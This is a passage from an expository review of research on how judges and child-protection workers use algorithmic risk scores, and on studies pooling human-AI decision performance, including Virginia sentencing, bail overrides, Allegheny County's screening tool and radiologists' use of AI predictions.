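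The tool estimates the chance of another felony conviction within three years. Its inputs include age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 points for five or more earlier terms in jail or prison. If the score is below a cut-off, a checked box on the judge's form recommends an alternative punishment, but the judge can ignore the recommendation. The alternative is probation or, for people facing prison, possibly a short jail term.

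Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool's recommendations influenced judges. Defendants just above the cut-off, who were not recommended for diversion, were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But judges diverted only 44% of the people for whom the tool recommended it, and they diverted 16% of those for whom it did not.

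To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders with others before and after 2002. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest, although the tool was intended only to make sentences more lenient. These changes canceled out, so neither the incarceration rate nor the average sentence changed detectably.

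In Kentucky, by contrast, lenient bail for high-risk defendants hardly changed, probably because judges there could already hear the risk level. Virginia's judges had no score before 2002, so an unchecked box was new information to them that a defendant was not among the safest.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders had the opposite purpose. It raised the top of the recommended sentencing range for people with high scores and never lowered it. Yet after the state adopted it, the incarceration rate for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Sentences rose for high scorers but fell by more for low scorers. The form gave no probability of reoffending, so judges could not have learned from it that these offenders were safer than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac explain the drop with their Willie Horton hypothesis, that a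 low score protects judges from blame. If they are right, low scores gave judges this protection even though the tool never recommended leniency.

### Why reoffending did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell, although moving jail time from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced it. In their main analysis, the share of nonviolent offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about 1 percentage point. Some other versions of the analysis suggested a small fall in new charges over five or seven years, but those versions also showed slightly longer sentences, which alone would prevent some crime.

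One possible reason is that judges had goals other than preventing crime. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. After Virginia adopted the tool, incarceration of young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation of judges following the tool completely, the increase was 15 points, and sentences were about 50% longer. Judges prevented most of that increase, but they gave up much of the tool's ability to sort people by risk, because youth is among the best predictors of reoffending.

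Jail does not seem to have made high-risk people near the cut-off more likely to offend later, which would have offset the crimes prevented while they were locked up. People just above the cut-off served more time than people just below it, and were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven.

The possible reduction in new charges was also small. Among people on the margin of a prison sentence, the risk of a new felony charge was about 13 percentage points higher in the top third of scores than in the bottom third. If the tool led judges to incarcerate a top-third defendant instead of a bottom-third one in 5 of every 100 cases, it would prevent less than one new felony charge per 100 defendants. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complicated model, which sorted people about as well as Virginia's points table, so a better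 formula would probably not have helped much.

Judges also used the tool less over time. The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and later was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40%. As in Kentucky, the effect may have depended on training and novelty, or judges may have decided that the scores weren't useful. Judges disagreed about the tool from the start. *Judging Risk*, a study by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, found that Virginia's judges varied greatly in their use of it and were divided in their attitudes to it.

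### Race in Virginia's courts

Virginia's scores differed by race before any judge saw them. Among people with the same recommended sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rated low-risk. Differences in past incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the gap.

The 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper found no statewide change in racial disparities after the state adopted the tool. The estimate was imprecise, and the data were compatible with an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the tool was adopted, so the higher scores it gave those defendants did not necessarily widen the gap.

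In the half of courts where sentences changed most at the cut-off, however, the probability of incarceration for Black defendants rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants (p < 0.10), and their sentences became about 17% longer (p < 0.05). Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it.

The way Stevenson and Doleac chose these courts could have produced part of the result. Scores exist only for the years after adoption, so some judges would have qualified because, by chance, they were unusually harsh in those years with people above the cut-off, or unusually lenient with people below it. Black defendants were more often above the cut-off, so selecting such judges would tend to show a wider racial gap after adoption even if the tool had no effect. Stevenson and Doleac see little reason to expect this kind of error, but choosing the courts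 with one set of cases and measuring the racial gap with another would test for it.

Black defendants might not have fared better if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. In the simulation, full compliance raised their probability of incarceration by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants. The increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the simulated judges gave low-risk people facing prison a short jail term instead of no jail. But in Kentucky, the racial gap would have been smaller if judges had followed the recommendations. The effect of discretion on racial gaps therefore depends on what the tool recommends and what judges would otherwise do.

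### Comparing the courts with the experiments

Virginia's records show a pattern like the one in Green and Chen's first experiment, where high scores had more influence when the defendant was Black. In the higher-risk group, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. In the low-risk group, the difference was not statistically significant.

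Virginia has no scores from before 2002, so the resemblance is weaker than it looks. Like the deviation gap in Green and Chen's experiment, the 3-point difference may be left over from unequal treatment that was at least as large without the tool.

Albright could compare Kentucky decisions from before and after the law because the records let her calculate scores for the earlier cases. After the law, a racial gap opened among defendants with the same score, but it was in lenient decisions, where Green and Chen's first experiment found no difference. The gap arose because the judges who responded least to the scores had the most Black defendants. Green and Chen's experiments ruled this out by design. Their participants judged defendants picked at random, so people who ignored the score saw about the same mix of races as people who followed it.

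A closer test of Green and Chen's finding would compare how much the same judge's decisions change at a risk-score cut-off for Black and for white defendants. If a "high risk" label made a judge much harsher with Black defendants but only slightly harsher with white ones, that would be unequal deference in a real court. Few judges see enough defendants of both races near a cut-off to give a precise estimate, so researchers would have to make the comparison within each judge's cases and then combine the results across many judges.

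## When officials overrule the score: case records and interviews

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often departed from the tools' recommendations. An override can correct a tool's mistake or add a new one, and researchers often can't tell which because they observe outcomes for only some cases.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

A judge who agrees with all of an algorithm's risk scores may still override its recommendations because the judge wants to release more people than they call for. Other overrides may occur because the judge disagrees with the algorithm about who is risky. Only overrides of the second kind test whether the judge predicts risk better than the algorithm.

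Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, isolated it by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 90 who have the lowest scores:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here $M_j$ is the share of the judge's released defendants who miss court or are arrested again, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the share who would do so if the court released the same number of people in order of their scores. A judge who accepts the scores but is more lenient than the recommendations has a difference of zero. A positive difference means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

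The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges saw two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The tool recommended detention only for people who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

The court assigned judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place. This let the economists estimate $M_{s(j)}$ as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull had done in New York, by extending the line relating judges' misconduct rates to their release rates up to a release rate of 100%. They did this separately for defendants at or below each score to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at a range of release rates. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing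 and 14.7% for all defendants.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

On average, misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under judges' decisions than under the algorithm's at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people.

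The comparison with a lottery is the least certain of these results. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share of judges could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released went on to misconduct. If the rate for all defendants was 14.7%, then only about 9% of the detained defendants would have done so, which would make them much safer than the people judges released. A more flexible way of extending the line puts the overall rate at 13.5%, which implies about 2% for the detained. It is hard to believe that judges choose whom to detain that badly, so the line may be somewhat too low at the end where it matters most.

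The comparison with the algorithm depends less on that line, because at low scores at least one judge usually released everyone. When the economists extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A judge who was 1 point worse than another in the first half of the period was still about 0.7 points worse, on average, in the second half.

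Judges were probably not pursuing a goal other than preventing misconduct, as Virginia's judges did when they spared young offenders, because the law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the economists counted only new violent arrests. Judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of them had a smaller gap than the algorithm did in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and judges who were more accurate than the algorithm tended to be fairer as well.

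This does not contradict the Dane County trial, where the judge's decisions looked better than the tool's recommendations partly because the county's grid was so harsh. Comparing at the same release rate removes that difference in harshness.

### What the more accurate judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues classed judges as "low-skill" if they were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm and everyone else as "high-skill", so the high-skill group includes more than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above. Those averages imply that the high-skill judges handled about a fifth of the cases.

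The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the tool's inputs. Officials in the two groups also had similar experience and politics. The one clear difference in background was that former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information that the tool left out. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people when a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors did predict misconduct. Low-skill judges also set money bail more often, while high-skill judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment.

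That last difference suggests that the high-skill judges' advantage may have come partly from choosing better conditions. If supervision or treatment prevents some misconduct, defendants will have a lower misconduct rate under a judge who orders more of it, even if that judge is no better at predicting who is risky.

Judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Some judges heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge had usually granted. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, then recovered. It fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 points for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released hardly changed, so the extra detentions did not appear to catch riskier people. Release rates fell by 5.6 points among low-skill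 judges and rose by 0.2 points among high-skill judges, though chance could just about explain that difference.

A frightening case made judges harsher for a few days, and almost all of the effect fell on non-white defendants. The scores stayed the same, and judges did not necessarily trust them more for one group. Green and Chen's experiments could not detect racial gaps that open in this way.

Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about what they considered when deciding whether to set money bail. High-skill judges were 19 percentage points less likely to give above-median weight to demographic facts, and race accounted for most of that difference. They were 16 points more likely to give above-median weight to factors such as mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. With so few judges, both differences are only borderline statistically significant. The survey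 also didn't record which way race counted, so a judge who gave it weight could have been more lenient toward Black defendants. But low-skill judges reported giving more weight to race, which the law lets them consider only if it helps predict misconduct.

### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have overruled their tool with better results. The county, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of a report. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, hotline workers decide whether to "screen in" the report, meaning to investigate it.

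Workers see a score from 1 to 20. In the tool's first version, they saw a "mandatory screen-in" flag instead of a score for the riskiest reports, though supervisors could override the flag if they recorded a reason.

For more than a year, a technical fault caused some of the tool's database queries to return zeros, so some families' scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with recalculated scores they should have seen. The fault made this comparison possible, since no agency could ethically have shown workers wrong scores on purpose.

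Workers investigated 66% of reports flagged as mandatory, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Those extra investigations were often justified, since the county later provided services in more than half of the investigated reports with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers investigated noticeably less often when a score was too high, but only at the top of the scale.

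Workers could have produced this pattern without noticing the fault. They could look up most of the family's records themselves, and they knew what the caller had said. Someone who never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families with alarming records.

The displayed score seems to have mattered little for the riskiest families. Workers investigated reports that deserved the mandatory flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. But they investigated 58% of such reports before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterwards. Perhaps having to run the tool made workers read the records more carefully. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, write that the county previously had little guidance on how to use those records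 and no way to confirm that workers had reviewed them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that workers caught errors partly because they had learned to make these decisions before there was a score, an advantage that may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without the tool. It reports no evidence that this difference varied by the child's race. Following the score more closely is not necessarily a mistake, but it would leave fewer people to notice the next fault.

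### Did hotline workers reduce the racial gap?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. It reported that the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 20 percentage points under that policy, and that workers reduced it to 9. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

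| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59% of these children, while workers investigated about 47%, so the cut-off could explain some of the difference between their gaps. Based on the published counts, a stricter policy of investigating only children with a mandatory flag would have investigated 27% of the children, with a gap of 11.7 points. Interpolating between the two policies gives a rough estimate of 15 or 16 points for the gap at the workers' own rate, which is still twice as large as theirs.

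Departing from the tool at random would also have narrowed the gap, however, so a smaller gap does not prove that workers corrected a bias. Ruling this out requires knowing whether their departures were accurate, and the corrected data changed the answer. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers for 46.5%. In the corrected one, the tool was right for 48.4% and workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. The evidence from the technical fault is more helpful, because workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones, and random departures would not have produced that pattern.

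In July 2021, the researchers watched 13 hotline workers and supervisors at work and interviewed them. Most of their disagreements with the tool were unrelated to race. One worker wanted to dismiss a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, which made investigating the home pointless. Another wanted to investigate a low-scoring report that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. A blog post by GroupLens (2022), a research lab involved in the study, describes a worker who thought a prison term from ten years earlier was irrelevant.

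Nine of the 13 workers thought the tool overrated families with long histories in public systems, such as welfare, public medical services or the courts. Black families in the county have more of that history on average, so a worker who gives it less weight will narrow the racial gap without considering race. Five caseworkers also said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. Cheng and colleagues had shown the workers statistics on racial gaps before asking how they kept decisions fair, which may have influenced the answers. The interviews also took place three years after the decisions they are meant to explain.

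### What the tool changed

Rittenhouse and colleagues criticize Cheng and colleagues' comparison as purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to work without a person. They instead studied how decisions changed when the county adopted it, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they are not neutral about it.)

Before the county adopted the tool in August 2016, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child. The gap was 6 points among reports with the same score, which the researchers calculated afterwards for this period. After the county adopted the tool, the overall gap fell by 3.3 points and the gap at equal scores fell by 3.1.

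The racial gap in removing children from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Abuse reports could also serve as a comparison group for that result, since the law required the county to investigate all of them, with or without a score. Investigators who visit families never see the score, so the change probably came from which families the hotline sent them to.

Most of the effect was among high-scoring reports, which are investigated by default unless a supervisor approves dismissing them. This resembles Albright's finding in Kentucky that a recommendation can change decisions independently of the information in the score. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, investigation rates for high-scoring reports rose for both races after the tool was introduced, slightly more for white children. Part of the narrowing therefore came from investigating more high-risk white families.

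Stapleton and colleagues' table shows a fall of only 0.7 points over a similar change. They counted children instead of reports and had 19 months of data from before the tool instead of more than six years. The direction is the same, but the size of the effect evidently depends on such choices.

So the gap narrowed when workers began using the tool, and it would have widened if the tool had replaced them. Both can be true. Suppose that 60 of 100 Black families and 40 of 100 white families have high scores:

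| | High-scoring families investigated | Low-scoring families investigated | Black families overall | White families overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 100% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Workers without the tool | 65% Black, 50% white | 35% Black, 30% white | 53% | 38% | 15 points |
| Workers with the tool | 65% | 30% | 51% | 44% | 7 points |

The tool's gap comes from the difference in scores, and its strict cut-off carries all of that difference into the decisions. The workers' original gap comes mostly from treating families with the same score differently. Here the tool ends that unequal treatment, while workers still consider other facts and so respond less sharply to the score.

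Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that both kinds of error became less common for Black and white children alike, so the gap did not shrink at either group's expense. But they defined errors by whether a child was later removed from home. A caseworker pointed out to Cheng and colleagues that only the agency can remove a child, so investigating a family itself raises the chance of a removal. A decision to investigate can therefore look correct partly because the investigation led to the removal.

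### Judges who never looked at the tool

An official who departs from a recommendation may never have considered it. In July 2020, Pennsylvania's criminal courts began using a sentencing tool that scores a defendant's risk of another conviction. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges about the tool. Only two said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did.

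The tool gave the judges little to consult. The state's sentencing commission had received more than 100 public comments on it, most of them hostile, and had removed the most controversial parts one by one. The final version does not show the score. If a defendant is rated low or high risk, the sentencing form says "Additional Information", a suggestion that the judge order a background report. The judge can't tell from that label alone whether the risk is low or high.

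Judges already had habits about ordering background reports, and nearly half of those interviewed did not find the reports useful. A report can also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks because of a computer program. Other judges did not know that the tool existed, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that it was in use. About half the judges worried that such tools ignore a defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But most judges followed the state's sentencing guidelines and wanted more data, including evidence on which sentences reduce reoffending. Pruss therefore blames the way the state designed and introduced the tool more than any general distrust of algorithms.

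Only 17% of the judges whom Pruss approached took part. They were probably more interested in risk tools than most judges, so those who declined may have used the tool even less. The commission's own figures are consistent with the interviews, since judges did not change how often they ordered reports.

In court records, a judge who ignores a tool looks the same as one who considers it and disagrees. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied were paying attention to the tool, since their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points between a score of 5 and a score of 6, where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Their overrides can therefore be used to test their judgment, whereas those in Pennsylvania mostly reflect whether anyone had read the form.

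### Why bail judges and hotline workers might differ

Hotline workers have better information to add than the bail judges did. The caller describes what is happening to the child now, which the tool does not use, and workers can ask follow-up questions or search county records. The bail judges usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. Much of the information judges had beyond the tool's inputs, such as an out-of-state address, was of doubtful value.

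Hotline workers also have more time and help than bail judges. A caseworker writes up each report and recommends a decision, and a supervisor reviews it. Colleagues often discuss difficult reports. If the caseworker overreacts, the supervisor has a chance to notice. A bail judge decides alone, which may be one reason a judge's alarm at an earlier case could carry over to the next defendant.

The incentives also differ, though the direction of their effect is less clear. Bail judges in the city could override the tool for any reason. Hotline workers needed approval to dismiss the highest-scoring reports, which may have prevented careless overrides but could also have discouraged good ones. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* that organizational pressure affected how much workers relied on their tool. Workers in Grimon and Mills's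 Colorado trial could ignore the score freely and children still seemed to benefit, so an approval requirement is not essential for a tool to help. Hotline workers in Allegheny County do not learn how their cases turn out, so better feedback can't explain their apparent advantage.

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers measured success. They tested how accurately bail judges predicted the algorithm's own target, at the judges' own release rate. Cheng and colleagues did not test workers that way, and they argue that workers are not trying to predict the same thing as the tool. Workers look for immediate danger, such as an empty refrigerator or a drunk parent, while the tool predicts whether a child will be in foster care within two years. More bail judges might have passed if they had been able to define success themselves.

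The studies also measure fairness differently. Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for people with the same misconduct potential, while Cheng and colleagues mainly compared investigation rates for all Black and white children. If children in one group face more danger on average, equal investigation rates would leave more of them unprotected. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose measure is closer to the bail study's, estimate that before the tool, workers were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They estimate that this gap also shrank afterwards, especially for high-scoring reports. By that measure, the hotline became fairer when workers gave the score more influence over the riskiest cases, where they had the least freedom to overrule it.

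## Pooled studies of accuracy

Most of the studies so far cover a single court, agency or group of volunteers. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, so it can show whether Green and Chen's result on accuracy is typical. They found that people with the score were more accurate than people without it, but less accurate than the score alone.

### Which experiments count, and how to read an effect size

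Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only those that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 results. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a judge does with a risk score.

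The experiments measured success in different ways, so Vaccaro and her co-authors converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

$$g = \frac{\text{average with AI} - \text{average of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much participants' results vary. If people on average get 70% of cases right without AI, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 76.4% right with AI, *g* is 0.64. If the results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

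A larger *g* does not always mean a larger gain in accuracy. Suppose all participants are equally skilled and get about 70% of cases right, so their scores differ only by chance. A gain of 5 percentage points then gives a *g* of about 0.6 if each person judges 30 cases, but about 1.1 if each judges 100, because scores vary less by chance on a longer test.

### Better than people, worse than the better partner

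People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, possibly because some with disappointing results went unpublished, so the true average could be lower. The pair did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

| Pair compared with the better partner | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
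|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creative tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

The results varied far more than chance can explain, so the overall average is a poor forecast for any particular court.

Using a risk score is a decision task, and pairs of people and AI did worse on those. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, such as writing text or making images, and their average gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI can share creative work, with the person supplying the idea and the AI doing the routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then has to choose between the two answers.

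The difference between the two kinds of task may partly reflect whether the person or the AI was better at each. *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers' follow-up to this study, finds that AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks.

When the AI was better than the person, the pair performed 0.74 standard deviations better than the person alone and 0.54 worse than the AI alone. The AI's lead was therefore about 1.28 standard deviations, and the pair closed about 58% of it. This is a rough estimate because the two comparisons may use different standard deviations. But it is close to the three-fifths of the gap that participants closed in Green and Chen's first experiment, which suggests that those participants used the score about as well as people usually use a stronger algorithm.

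### Why a stronger algorithm is hard to improve on

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, who had the same kind of participants do different tasks with AI that was equally accurate on each.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

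They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that each task had two possible answers, that people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, and that people kept any answer the AI agreed with. On hotel reviews, participants must then have resolved about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, compared with 69% if they had always followed it. On birds, they must have resolved about 86% correctly, compared with 61% if they had always ignored it.

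Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive general conditions under which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. These conditions depend on each correcting the other's errors. Suppose that in 100 cases only the AI is right in 30 and only the person is right in 10. If the person wrongly rejects 10 of those 30 correct answers, the pair can only match the AI's accuracy, even if the person corrects the AI in all 10 cases where only the person is right.

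An official who is often right to overrule a tool can still make its results worse. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and his co-authors report a "dominance trap", where the AI's large advantage over people made them less likely to correct its errors.

### Experiments with newer systems

The 2024 results cover systems that researchers tested before mid-2023, and the pattern was less clear in the later studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss compared with the better of the person or the system working alone.

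The October 2026 release of *AutoAnalysis* has 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but, as in earlier evidence, worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

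This update does not directly cover court tools, because it excludes simple predictive models. It also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the systems it covers are probably well behind the best current models. In the studies it pooled, people recruited through online task websites, as Green and Chen's participants were, gained less from AI than other participants did. Green and Chen's results may therefore understate how much a score could help trained staff, though the studies that recruited this way could also differ from the rest in other ways.

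Medical studies show that the evidence on professionals is still thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten suitable studies but could pool only two for diagnostic accuracy. They estimated that clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided physicians.

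### Would practice help?

People might use AI better if they had time to learn its strengths. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them the right answers.

In studies that gave participants feedback, the pair's average *g* against the better partner was 0.12, compared with −0.17 in studies that did not. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice: the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. But none of these studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

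When Green and Chen assigned feedback at random, it made predictions less accurate than showing only the score did. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. People can learn to identify birds in photographs because each photograph has a right answer, whereas a single defendant's outcome reveals little about whether a risk estimate was correct. Berger and his co-authors warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning, and the feedback judges receive is both noisy and delayed.

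Another option is to combine separate judgments statistically, so that nobody has to decide whether to trust the advice. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because the two made different errors. People and algorithms can therefore each have useful information that the other lacks, even when a person who sees the algorithm's advice fails to combine the two well.

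### How radiologists lost the value of good advice

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with radiologists shows how this can happen. The economists varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's prediction for each chest X-ray and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. The economists measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best statistical combination of the AI and a radiologist would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their own toward them, but on average became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

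Agarwal and his co-authors explain this with two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own view, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The equation that best fits their behavior uses log-odds, as Green and Chen's regression on detention did:

$$\text{new log-odds} = 0.88 \times \text{own log-odds} + 0.26 \times \text{AI evidence}$$

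The AI evidence is the log-odds of the AI's prediction minus the log-odds of the condition among patients in general. Someone who combined the information correctly would give both terms a weight of 1, but would count as evidence only what the AI added to their own reading.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist gives each of two patients a 50% chance of having it. The AI's estimates are 2% for the first patient and 30% for the second. Among many similar patients, 5% of those like the first and 35% of those like the second turn out to have the condition, so these rates are the best estimates.

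| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 50% | 50% |
| AI's prediction | 2% | 30% |
| Best estimate from both | 5% | 35% |
| Radiologist with the AI, by the equation | 39% | 59% |
| Same, with full weight on the AI evidence | 16% | 79% |

For the second patient, the AI evidence is log(0.3/0.7) − log(0.1/0.9), or 1.35. The radiologist's own estimate is 50%, which is log-odds of zero, so the new log-odds are 0.26 × 1.35, or 0.35, which is a 59% chance.

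The radiologist adjusts the first patient's estimate in the right direction, but not nearly far enough, and adjusts the second patient's in the wrong direction. The AI's 30% prediction for the second patient is above the usual 10%, so the radiologist treats it as further evidence of disease. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow on the X-ray, and it should be reassuring that an accurate AI estimates a lower risk than the radiologist did from the same shadow. Giving the AI more weight would improve the first estimate but make the error in the second even larger.

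Gains and losses of this kind nearly canceled out in the experiment. In the quarter of cases where the equation's second mistake should do no harm, the AI reduced the average error by 9.5 percentage points. In the 52% of cases where a radiologist might overreact, the error rose by 3.2 points. In the remaining 22.5%, where the mistake leads the radiologist in the wrong direction, the error rose by 4.2 points. The weighted average is an increase of about 0.2 points.

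A judge could make the same mistake with a risk score, since the judge and the score both rely on the defendant's criminal record. If a judge has read a long record and thinks the risk is 50%, a score of 30% should lower that estimate. But if most defendants score 15%, the judge might take the 30% to mean that this defendant is riskier than average and become more worried. Green and Chen's evidence of double-counting is consistent with this, but nobody has fitted this equation to judges' decisions.

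Other evidence partly supports this account. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds, in a separate experiment, that people give AI recommendations too little weight. But bad advice can still mislead people who give advice too little weight on average. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, respectively.

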